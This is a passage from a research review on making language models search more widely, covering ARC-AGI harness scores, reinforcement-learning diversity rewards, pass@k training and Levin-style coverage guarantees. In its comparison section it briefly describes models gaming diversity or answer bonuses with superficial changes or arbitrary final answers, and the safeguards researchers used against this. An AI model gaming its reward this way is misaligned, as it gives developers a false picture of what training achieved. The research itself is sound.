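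ARC Prize's 2026 results, published on December 4, show the same gap in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%. The two models with both scores are 20.5 points apart in the standard harness and 2.5 points apart with the adapter, so the standard harness may partly measure how well a model writes notes to itself.

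This also casts some doubt on the earlier failure analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model that names the mirror effect and then switches to Tetris might lack persistence, but it might also have lost the reasoning that led it to the mirror.

### One model, four harnesses

Several teams have since reported near-perfect scores on the 25 public games. Four results with GPT-5.6 Sol show roughly what each kind of harness added.

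| Harness | Score on the public games | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% | Moves and brief notes |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and summaries |
| NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1% | Memory, code, and a prediction with every batch of moves |
| Schema | 95.35% | Rules as a program, planning inside it, and reruns of weak games |

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that submits its moves in batches and must predict what each batch will do. A wrong prediction shows at once that the agent has misunderstood a rule, so the game serves as the verifier. Such a check might have helped Opus 4.7, which won a level on a wrong theory and then kept that theory. The NVIDIA agent completed 170 of the 183 levels, but its score was lower, at 85.1%, because it also depends on the number of moves.

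Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), goes further. It has the model turn the 64×64 grid into objects and variables, then write a program that predicts how each action changes them. The harness tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and the model uses the program to try out many plans before acting, without using any moves in the game. This allows a wider search over plans rather than rules, but the score depends on having found the right rules first.

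Some of Schema's score also comes from ordinary breadth, because any game that scored below 80 at extra-high effort got a second run at maximum effort, and the better result counted. With Claude models, Opus 4.8 played first and the stronger Fable 5 replayed the low-scoring games, for a combined 98.98%. The better run was picked using the benchmark's own score, a perfect verifier that a solver would not have on a new problem.

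Taken at face value, the scores mean that memory alone accounts for 25 of the 72 points between the standard harness and OO Agents, and that code, checked predictions and the rest of the design account for the other 47. But the budgets differ, and the OO Agents paper calls its comparison with the standard harness indicative. A simpler design may be enough. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, cites research in which a model kept its full history in an external log and looked up only the relevant parts. It used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness, with similar scores. If that holds, writing rules as programs may matter less than keeping a good record of what happened.

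One public-set harness does include a device for widening the search. NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO, a general-purpose coding agent, raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. AVO has persistent memory, tools, and a supervisor that watches the search and can step in when progress stalls. The supervisor could get an agent out of what Papailiopoulos calls an idea basin. In earlier work on making code for graphics chips faster, the same agent explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The ARC-AGI-3 score does not show how much of the gain came from the supervisor and how much from the memory and tools.

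Developers reported all these scores for their own systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that it cannot verify such results. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize does not accept public-set scores as a measure of progress because developers can tune systems to the public games. In an extreme case from ARC Prize's testing, reported by the website Noqta, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another when using a harness tuned to particular public games.

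A harness can also openly supply the answers. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes agents that learn from one another, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% with the help of manuals written by GPT-5.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash could evidently carry out the solutions, but the score is little evidence of whether it could have found them, since GPT-5.6 had already done the searching. The provider adapter contains no such information about the games, so its verified scores on the semi-private set are much better evidence of what a model can find for itself.

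### Breadth under a fixed budget

The ARC Prize contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits hardware and running time, so entrants have to choose between generating more candidates and making better use of each one. In December 2026 four teams passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Better harnesses do not account for all of this rise, because the open models available to entrants had also improved a great deal.

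The entry Frieder describes uses different harnesses for the two versions of the benchmark. For ARC-AGI-2, agents work in parallel to widen the search, and a refiner revises their answers. This is more flexible than a vote, which can return only a grid that some agent has produced. A refiner that sees one agent's left-column program and another's one-colour program can check which makes sense on the test input.

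For ARC-AGI-3, the same open model tests its ideas about a game with short batches of moves. It records confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its working memory fills up. The difference fits how the two versions are scored. A discarded program uses only computation in ARC-AGI-2, whereas an experiment in an ARC-AGI-3 game uses up moves, so it helps to learn as much as possible from each one. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. One submission for each version also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to isolate how much the harness contributed to the result.

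Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger model, scored 70.3% in the standard harness. The contest may have used different games, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest how much a frontier model loses when it can't keep its reasoning. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers with a harness that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code.

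Extra machinery doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of the winning entries at the contest's first milestone got its best score with all of its extra machinery turned off. The entrant also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

The best evidence for breadth comes from a very cheap program search that uses no neural network, described in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It evolves combinations of grid operations and favours short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds of processor time and costing a fraction of a cent per puzzle.

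Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. But a weaker system can improve on a stronger one only by solving puzzles that the stronger one misses. The weaker system probably did so here because it proposes candidates in a completely different way.

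## Which training methods make a model search more widely?

Several research groups have tried to give a single model the kind of variety that the two combined ARC systems had. They changed what reinforcement learning rewards or which examples the model learns from.

### Rewarding answers the model rarely gives

Each step of reinforcement learning samples new attempts at the training questions. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted how many questions a model had solved so far during training and how many distinct answers it had given. They compared these counts with those from the same number of attempts by the base model without reinforcement learning. With Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the model in training solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more.

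During training, the models also gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had never solved. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved questions, much like the negative interference that Nguyen, La and colleagues measured.

The proposed remedy is a bonus for rare answers. Even with a large number of attempts, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, so a program can easily count them. If the model has given an answer *N* times, the bonus is

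min(1, 1/√*N*)

which is 1 for a new answer, 0.5 for one it has given four times and 0.1 for one it has given 100 times. This bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that it kept drawing the models back to answers that had already proved wrong.

Two variants did better. One subtracts a constant from the bonus. If the constant is 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty once an answer has appeared more than four times. The other penalises repetition only within the current group of attempts. If five of eight attempts give the same answer, each of the five loses 4/8 multiplied by a small scaling factor. The table shows scores on competition mathematics at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

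| Model and training set | Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, easier problems | GRPO | 21.5% | 39.5% |
| | Bonus minus a constant | 22.8% | 41.7% |
| | Repetition penalty | 23.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, harder problems | GRPO | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| | Bonus minus a constant | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| | Repetition penalty | 41.2% | 59.4% |

Much of the repetition penalty's gain at 32 attempts came from avoiding the damage that long training does. At its best point in training, the Llama model solved 46.5% of the problems in 32 attempts with plain GRPO and 46.7% with the penalty. A developer who stopped training at the right time would therefore have gained almost no coverage from the penalty, although single-attempt accuracy was still about a point higher with it.

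The repetition penalty made answers more varied on unsolved questions, where variety was most useful. Groups of eight attempts at these questions contained 5.4 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO, while on solved questions both methods gave about 2.3. Song and colleagues also trained Llama on 996 questions that the base model had failed 512 times each. Llama solved more of these when trained with the bonuses than with GRPO, but training on the 996 questions did not improve test scores with any method.

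### Rewarding rare strategies

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu and colleagues propose Uniqueness-Aware RL, which rewards rare strategies rather than new answers. A bonus for new answers cannot reward a second way of reaching the right answer, because every correct attempt at a mathematics problem ends in the same answer.

Suppose a model makes four correct attempts at a problem, three using strategy A and one using strategy B. In its simplest form, RLVR gives each attempt a reward of 1. A rarity-weighted reward divides each attempt's reward by the number of attempts that used the same strategy.

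| Strategy | Correct attempts | Plain reward: each | Plain reward: total | Rarity-weighted: each | Rarity-weighted: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain reward reinforces strategy A three times as much as B because the model used A three times as often, while the weighted reward reinforces both equally.

GRPO, however, would learn nothing from this group with or without the weights, because every attempt's advantage, its score relative to the group's average, is zero. The weights make a difference only when some attempts fail. Hu and colleagues multiply GRPO's usual advantage by the weight:

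advantage = (1/*f*^*α*) · (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

Here *f* is the number of attempts in the group that share the strategy, *r* is the attempt's reward, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the weighting. Adding four wrong attempts to the example makes a group of eight, in which the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each correct attempt then has an unweighted advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The totals for the two strategies are again 3 and 1 without the weights, and 1 and 1 with them when *α* = 1.

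The same formula applies to wrong attempts. If four wrong attempts share one bad idea, each is penalised by 1/4, but if they try four different ideas, each is penalised by 1. The method therefore penalises a failed unusual idea more than a failed common one, although on a hard problem the unusual idea may be worth refining. It also can't encourage a strategy that doesn't appear in the group of attempts. If the model uses a strategy in 5% of its attempts, about two-thirds of groups of eight won't contain it.

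To judge which attempts share a strategy, Hu and colleagues use a larger model from the same family, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when training the 7-billion-parameter version. The judge reads all eight attempts together, states its criteria and sorts the attempts into groups. For mathematics problems, it is instructed to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in individual steps. Another model then turns this written judgment into a list of group numbers. Judging is the main source of extra computation, because the larger model has to read every attempt on every training problem.

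On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved an average of 33.5% over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts after this training, compared with 27.3% after plain GRPO and 30.2% before reinforcement learning. Gains on medical cases were tiny (69.0% against 68.6%). On difficult mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering many academic subjects, the method beat GRPO but only matched the starting model when budgets went up to 256 attempts. Hu and colleagues report that single-attempt accuracy did not fall.

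They also counted strategies by hand on their 20 competition problems. In 32 attempts, the trained model found more of the known methods than the starting model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On the geometry problem where the starting model had found two of five methods, the trained model found all five. On a counting problem it found three of four, up from one. But this count didn't include a model trained by plain GRPO, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rarity weights.

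### Putting different lines of thought in one response

A model can also pursue several approaches within a single response, but training it to write two paths and then a summary of both does not ensure that the paths differ. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,156 pairs of paths from a model trained with an existing method, Parallel-R1. A language model judge gave 62% of the pairs a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

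Their method, Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), adds a small reward when the paths start differently:

reward = correctness + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × diversity

Correctness and format are each 1 or 0, and format checks that the response has a properly written parallel section. Diversity is the share of path pairs whose first token differs. To keep the model from chasing variety at the expense of accuracy, the two extra terms apply in only two of every ten training steps. The researchers first taught the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the format from examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. These are the shares of AIME 2025 problems solved:

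| Attempts | DPT | Parallel-R1 | GRPO, one line of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| 16 | 40.2% | 38.5% | 33.3% |
| 64 | 49.2% | 47.9% | 48.3% |
| 128 | 53.5% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| 256 | 57.0% | 50.9% | 56.0% |

Between 64 and 256 attempts, DPT's score rose by 7.8 points and Parallel-R1's by 3.0. But plain GRPO's rose by 7.7, so DPT seems to have avoided a weakness of Parallel-R1 more than it improved on ordinary training. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so DPT's one-point lead over GRPO at 256 attempts is about a third of a problem. The lead was clearer at 16 attempts, where it was about seven points.

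The diversity reward adds almost no computation to training because it is calculated by comparing two tokens. DPT's responses were shorter than GRPO's (1,584 tokens per problem against 1,783), but GRPO used about 6% fewer tokens per solved problem (3,544 against 3,785). Writing four paths instead of two lowered single-attempt accuracy on three benchmarks and raised pass@16 on two of them.

### Shifting effort to harder problems

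Developers can also train directly for pass@k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first proposing this for language models. Walder and Karkhanis's method, PKPO, extends the idea to tasks with partial credit, such as those where a program is scored by the share of tests it passes. In PKPO, the model makes at least *k* new attempts at each problem in every training step.

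Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, showed that this is equivalent to ordinary training with a different reward for each problem. Their analysis assumes the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. A correct answer then earns

*k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹

instead of 1, where *p* is the model's success rate on that problem once training has reached its optimum. This is also the rate at which pass@k rises with *p*. With *k* = 4, a correct answer earns 3.4 when *p* is 5%, 0.5 when *p* is 50% and 0.004 when *p* is 90%, so the model gets almost no reward for becoming more reliable on problems it already solves.

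The researchers used this result to build a method called KAPPO. Before training, it samples the starting model on every problem to estimate the success rates and calculate the multipliers. This adds at most 5% to training time. Training then needs only one new attempt per problem. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, KAPPO matched PKPO at *k* = 2 and *k* = 4 with a fraction of the attempts.

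They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on older competition problems and tested them on AIME 2026. Training with *k* above 1 usually raised single-attempt accuracy less than ordinary training did, but gave better results when the models had more attempts. Tests on competitive programming showed the same pattern.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why single-attempt accuracy can fall. On any one problem, a change that raises pass@k also raises pass@1. But problems interfere with one another in training, so an update that helps with hard problems can make the model worse at easy ones. If the training objective gives the hard problems more influence, average single-attempt accuracy can drop.

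It is less clear that developers should train for the exact number of attempts (*k*) they plan to use. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a method combining signals from many values of *k* could beat one trained for a single *k*, even when both are tested at that *k*.

Making more attempts per training problem is a simpler option. Yue and colleagues found that making 32 attempts preserved more coverage than making eight, probably because larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces at least one success in 8% of groups of eight but in 28% of groups of 32. KAPPO avoids the need for four times as many attempts on problems that the model sometimes solves, but no multiplier can help when every attempt fails, because it would be multiplying zero.

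Training for pass@k also doesn't favour a second strategy on the same problem. Every correct attempt at a problem gets the same multiplier, so in the example of three attempts by A and one by B, all four earn equal rewards. Pass@k can rise because the model has some chance of solving more problems, even if it still uses one method for each.

### Limiting confidence in fine-tuning

As the fork experiments showed, ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples can narrow a model's search too. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any working. Between the first and fourth passes through the training data, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell from 65.2% to 44.5%.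 The model had become very confident in its most likely answer, which was usually wrong.

Their alternative loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct answer appears at least once in *N* attempts:

−log(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this multiplies the update from each example by

*Np*(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ).

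With *N* = 256, the update has 88% of its usual strength when *p* is 0.1%, 21% when *p* is 1% and almost none when *p* is 5%. The model stops gaining confidence in an answer once 256 attempts would probably find it. This applies the same idea as KAPPO's multiplier to worked examples.

When the training examples included reasoning steps, the loss had to use an estimate of *p* from samples, since many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. After five passes through the training data, the model solved 64.3% of problems within 64 attempts, against 60.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, but its single-attempt accuracy was lower, at 7.8% against 9.9%. Chen and colleagues, unlike *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, found that when models answered directly, they did best if the *N* used in training was close to the number of attempts they would get.

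They also applied the loss to machine-checked proofs, where the model chooses one proof step at a time. *N* controls roughly how many different steps the model spreads its probability over at each point. With eight steps, the model has about a one in 4,096 chance of producing a particular four-step proof, which is just within reach of the roughly 4,000 attempts that each theorem received. With 32, even a particular three-step proof is out of reach, at one in 32,768, but the model considers more options for short proofs.

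No single setting helped much. The best one raised the share of theorems proved from 55.6% to 56.5% on one test and from 37.4% to 39.5% on another. Pooling the attempts of five models with different settings raised the share to 62.2% and 43.6%, compared with 57.0% and 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same total number of attempts.

### Training a team of specialists

That result suggests training several models to complement one another from the start. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026), one language model has five adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and each adapter makes one of five attempts. Even if a single model uses five approaches equally often, five independent attempts will include all of them only 3.8% of the time.

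The adapters train together. In each group of five attempts, the method picks one correct attempt at random and rewards its adapter with 1 − *m*/5, where *m* is the number of correct attempts. An adapter that alone solves a problem gets 0.8. If four adapters solve it, the one picked gets 0.2. The reward has no explicit diversity term, but adapters earn higher rewards for solving problems the others miss, which encourages them to specialise.

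On Sudoku, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five adapters solved 80.3% of the puzzles in five attempts, compared with 74.2% when one adapter made all five attempts. Making the single adapter five times as large did not help. Five adapters trained separately also did worse than the five trained together. The adapters trained together often solved different puzzles. Only 6% of the puzzles were solved by all five, and 44% were solved by exactly one.

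The two systems take about the same order of computation to train, but the team's accuracy on a single attempt was lower on most of the four tasks, and it needs all five adapters. When an adapter was picked at random for each attempt, the team did worse than a single adapter on three of the four tasks.

### Learning from failed programs

SOAR widens search on ARC-AGI by training a model on the programs it wrote while searching, including the failed ones. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) first have a language model write 3,000 Python programs for each puzzle and then make 3,000 revisions, using feedback on which worked examples each program got wrong. They fine-tune the model on the results and search again.

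For most puzzles, the model writes no correct program to learn from, so SOAR changes the puzzle to fit a program that failed. In the 2×2 example, the bottom-left rule fails on example 1 because it outputs a grid of 0s. SOAR makes that grid the required output. The program then correctly solves a slightly different puzzle, and the model can train on the pair. The model learns only from revisions that turned a wrong program into a right one.

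The table shows scores on the 400 public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | One attempt | 6,000 attempts, no training | 6,000 attempts after SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.0% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.5% | 25.25% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-Large-2, 123 billion | 2.5% | 26.25% | 45.5% |

More attempts could not have replaced the training, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose search without training levelled off after about 5,200 attempts. Only about three to five points of each final score came from the models having searched the test puzzles in earlier rounds and trained on those programs, without seeing the answers. The pooled programs of five models of different sizes solved 52% of the puzzles, and the pool contained a correct program for 57.25%.

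Some variety in the training examples helped SOAR, which keeps up to 50 programs per puzzle. It got the best results when half were the most accurate programs and half the least accurate. With that mix, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 36.5% of the training puzzles with 3,000 programs per puzzle, compared with 34.3% when trained only on the most accurate programs and 29.3% without fine-tuning.

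SOAR does not reward diversity, and its programs for solved puzzles became steadily more alike. On unsolved puzzles, diversity fell after the first round and then held steady. The researchers cite low diversity as a likely reason progress slowed. The search also takes a lot of compute, with 2.4 million programs per round for the 400 training puzzles.

### Comparing the methods

The table below lists results from different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. It leaves out SOAR, which changes both the model and the search.

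| Method | What it encourages | Baseline | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty (Song and colleagues) | Different answers | GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.5% → 23.8% | 39.5% → 42.6% in 32 |
| Uniqueness-Aware RL (Hu and colleagues) | Different strategies | GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B on AIME | No reported loss | 27.3% → 33.5%, averaged over 1 to 256 |
| DPT (Qian and colleagues) | Different opening tokens | GRPO, Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 | 16.0% → 18.5% | 56.0% → 57.0% in 256 |
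| KAPPO (Matrenok and colleagues) | Effort on hard problems | Ordinary training, 4 and 7 billion parameters | Usually a smaller gain | A larger gain |
| Confidence-limiting loss (Chen and colleagues) | Effort on hard problems | Ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | 9.9% → 7.8% | 60.9% → 64.3% in 64 |
| Five adapters (Mahajan and colleagues) | Specialists | One adapter, Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku | Lower on most tasks | 74.2% → 80.3% in 5 |

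Methods that train a model to succeed within several attempts tend to lose some accuracy on a single attempt. Methods that add a reward for variety mostly avoid that loss, but a model may learn to score well on whatever measure of variety the reward uses by making only superficial changes to its answers.

Qian and colleagues check only whether two paths begin with different tokens, and they acknowledge that such paths can still follow the same strategy. This happens in their showcase example, a problem about how many complex numbers satisfy an equation. One path finds the number's two possible absolute values by factoring, and the other reaches the same values with a remark about the unit circle. The model got the correct answer, seven, by working out the angles after both paths had ended. Parallel-R1 answered eight because it made a mistake before its two paths began, and both paths repeated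 it. An independent path might have caught the mistake.

A model can exploit answer bonuses in a different way, by reasoning as usual and then writing an arbitrary answer at the end. Song and colleagues guard against this by leaving the answer tokens out of the update, so the model can earn the bonus only by changing its reasoning.

A language model that judges strategies is harder to fool with one changed word, but the model being trained could still describe a familiar calculation as a new method. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may sort attempts badly, especially when strategies overlap. Because a wrong attempt still gets a negative advantage, the model being trained cannot gain by inventing strategies that fail. At most, it can get a larger reward for correct attempts that only appear to differ.

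Pass@k training and the five adapters use no measure of diversity, so they depend only on the verifier. The adapters still came to favour different operators on a task that asked for an arithmetic expression relating three digits. This is some evidence of different strategies, but the task was very simple.

The largest model in these experiments was Mistral-Large-2, with 123 billion parameters, in the SOAR study. Chen and colleagues also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the other methods in the table used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The results do not show whether the gains would hold for larger models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

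Ordinary reinforcement learning may not cause the same narrowing on long, multi-step tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared models before and after this training on games, multi-turn programming and work in a computer terminal. With all three training algorithms, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. These models were small too, with around 4 to 8 billion parameters.

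## Could any training method guarantee full coverage?

Training methods that widen a model's search raise its coverage on particular tests, usually by a few percentage points. None has been proven to make the model find a solution whenever one exists. Such a guarantee is easy to get, even for an untrained model, but it puts no useful limit on how long the search takes.

### Every solution has some chance

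The formula for a language model's token probabilities never gives exactly zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution has some chance of writing any text up to its maximum length. With repeated attempts, it will eventually find any solution that fits within that length, such as a proof or program. This takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

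Common settings remove this guarantee. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability. If every route to a solution includes an excluded token, *p* is exactly zero and no number of attempts will find that solution.

Even if a model samples from the full distribution, finding a solution can take an impractical number of tokens. Suppose the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds is one in a billion, and each attempt uses 56,000 tokens, as o3-preview's did. The expected total is 56 trillion tokens for one problem, which would cost about $15 million at DeepSeek V4 Flash's price of $0.27 per million. Many solutions are far less likely. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, *p* is 10⁻²⁰.

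Better scheduling reduces the number of tokens needed to find a solution. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that sampling whole attempts until one succeeds can take infinitely long on average, because a model may fall into a chain of thought that never ends. Restarting after a fixed number of tokens avoids this. If 2% of attempts succeed within 5,000 tokens and 10% within 50,000, restarting at 5,000 takes 250,000 tokens per success on average, while restarting at 50,000 takes 500,000.

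Achille and Soatto also describe a search that keeps many unfinished attempts open and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. To find a given solution, it generates at most about twice as many tokens as the solution's length divided by its probability. For a 56,000-token solution with a probability of one in a billion, that limit is 112 trillion tokens, so a systematic search can still need far too many tokens when *p* is tiny.

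### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin published a more famous guarantee in 1973. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, explains it by starting with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Levin's universal search does this with every possible program, giving a program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time. The shares add up to no more than 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

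In practice the search can proceed in rounds, as in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. Each round has a time limit *T*. The search gives every program up to its share of *T*, including the time to check its output, then doubles *T* and starts again. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the time bound for any program that solves the problem:

total time ≤ 2^ℓ × (time to run the program + time to check its output)

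If running and checking each program takes a millisecond, the search finds a 20-bit program within about 17 minutes, but a 40-bit program, the length of five characters of ordinary text, can take up to 35 years.

The factor 2^ℓ depends only on the length of the program, not on the size of the problem. For problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, no method can therefore beat Levin search by more than a constant factor. But the constant is usually too large for the search to be usable in this form. Hutter reduced the factor to five by running only programs that come with a proof of correctness, but his method adds a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

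### Adding an enumerator to a model

Levin search favours short programs because it has no other information about which ones will work. A trained model has such information, and Achille and Soatto show that the bound still holds when the model's probabilities replace the shares based on length. The slowdown is then, up to a constant, one divided by the probability the model gives to the right program.

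They also prove that the amount of information the training data shares with the solution limits how much training can speed up the search. Each shared bit can at most halve the number of tries. If the right program is 40 bits long and the data supplies 30 of those bits, about a thousand tries are enough instead of a trillion.

Training can't do this for every program, because the probabilities must add up to 1. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 bits, so however a developer trains the model, it can't give all of them a chance better than one in 1.1 trillion. A developer can, however, put a floor under the probabilities by letting the model propose 99% of the programs and drawing the other 1% at random, with short programs favoured as in Levin search:

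probability of a program = 0.99 × (model's probability) + 0.01 × 2^(−ℓ)

This mixture needs only about 1% more tries on problems that the model is good at, and it guarantees every program some chance of being written, whatever training did to the model. But for a 40-bit program that the model would never write, the expected number of tries is 100 × 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁴. The random draws help only when the model's own chance of writing the program is below roughly one in 100 trillion.

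Splitting computing time instead of tries takes less computation, because running a short program is much less work than writing a chain of thought. Even so, at a millisecond per program, a search using 1% of one processor's time would take about 3,200 years to run a trillion programs.

### What explicit search covers on ARC-AGI

Brute force does better when the programs are short and built from suitable parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that a search without any AI would solve at least half of the original ARC-AGI puzzles, but would have to try over 100 million programs per puzzle. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the worked examples. The comparison is rough because the scores differ, but the language model cut the number of candidates by a factor of nearly 50,000.

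A hand-built guide can be very cheap too. AlexNot, the evolutionary program search by Case and Danger, uses hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest which operations to try. It costs about $0.000035 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and gets through 240 puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. If a solved puzzle is worth $5, AlexNot is worth running whenever its chance of solving the puzzle is above 0.0007%.

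AlexNot doesn't guarantee coverage, however. An evolutionary search can skip whole regions of its space, and AlexNot solved only 13.33% of the public puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is also hard for this kind of method because its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. Spending a dollar per puzzle would allow about 29,000 times as much searching, but in a blind search with 100 possible operations per step, that would reach programs only a little more than two steps longer.

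### A language to search in

Enumerating programs covers only the rules that the programming language can express. Suppose a language for grid puzzles has 100 operations, including "fill with the bottom-left colour", but no way to refer to "the one colour that appears anywhere". A search through all 10,000 two-step programs could still miss the right rule for the 2×2 puzzle. Adding operations makes a miss less likely but lengthens the search. With 200 operations instead of 100, the number of five-step programs rises from 10 billion to 320 billion.

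Python avoids the first problem, since it can express any rule that a computer can follow. But there are about 10³⁹⁵ possible strings of 200 characters, so a search needs very good guidance. The research review *ARC-AGI 2025* sketches a basic architecture for searching through programs and calls it "horribly inefficient". Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* reports that two people spent about three months getting language models to write Python for ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles.

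Frieder also had a language model write and test programs for ARC-AGI-2, and scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The two projects differed in many ways, including the model and the software around it, but they show how much the result depends on what guides the search when the programming language is rich. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, had argued that beating the benchmark would require program search as well as deep learning.

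A small language still has the advantage that a search can check every short rule in it and prove that none fits. A language model's failed attempts cannot prove this, however many there are.

### No guarantee without a verifier

Levin search checks the output of every program it runs, because most programs produce nonsense. Without a check, the search would eventually produce the right answer and keep going. A computer could list all 10,000 possible answers to the 2×2 puzzle in a fraction of a second. The list would contain the grid of 8s, but nothing in it would show that this grid was the right answer.

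The check also has to be quick, because the bound includes the time it takes. Suppose a person needs an hour to judge a business plan. Finding a plan that takes a 20-bit program to produce could then require about a million hours of reading, or some 500 years of full-time work. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that in earlier uses of language models, producing a correct answer was often not much harder than verifying one. Generating extra candidates is inefficient in such cases.

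An incomplete verifier causes a different failure, because the search stops at the first program that passes. On the 2×2 puzzle, that program could store the three example outputs and print a blank grid for any other input. Favouring short programs guards against this when the outputs are long, but these outputs have only four cells, so storing them takes little space.

Hutter says the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems. Training a second model as the verifier doesn't restore the guarantee, because that model would have to be right about every candidate, including ones unlike anything in its training data.

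Even with a perfect verifier, a solver can't always determine when to give up. A search through all possible proofs will find a proof of a mathematical statement if one exists, and a proof checker will recognise it, but otherwise the search runs forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can always determine in advance whether a proof exists.

### Does search have to be exponential?

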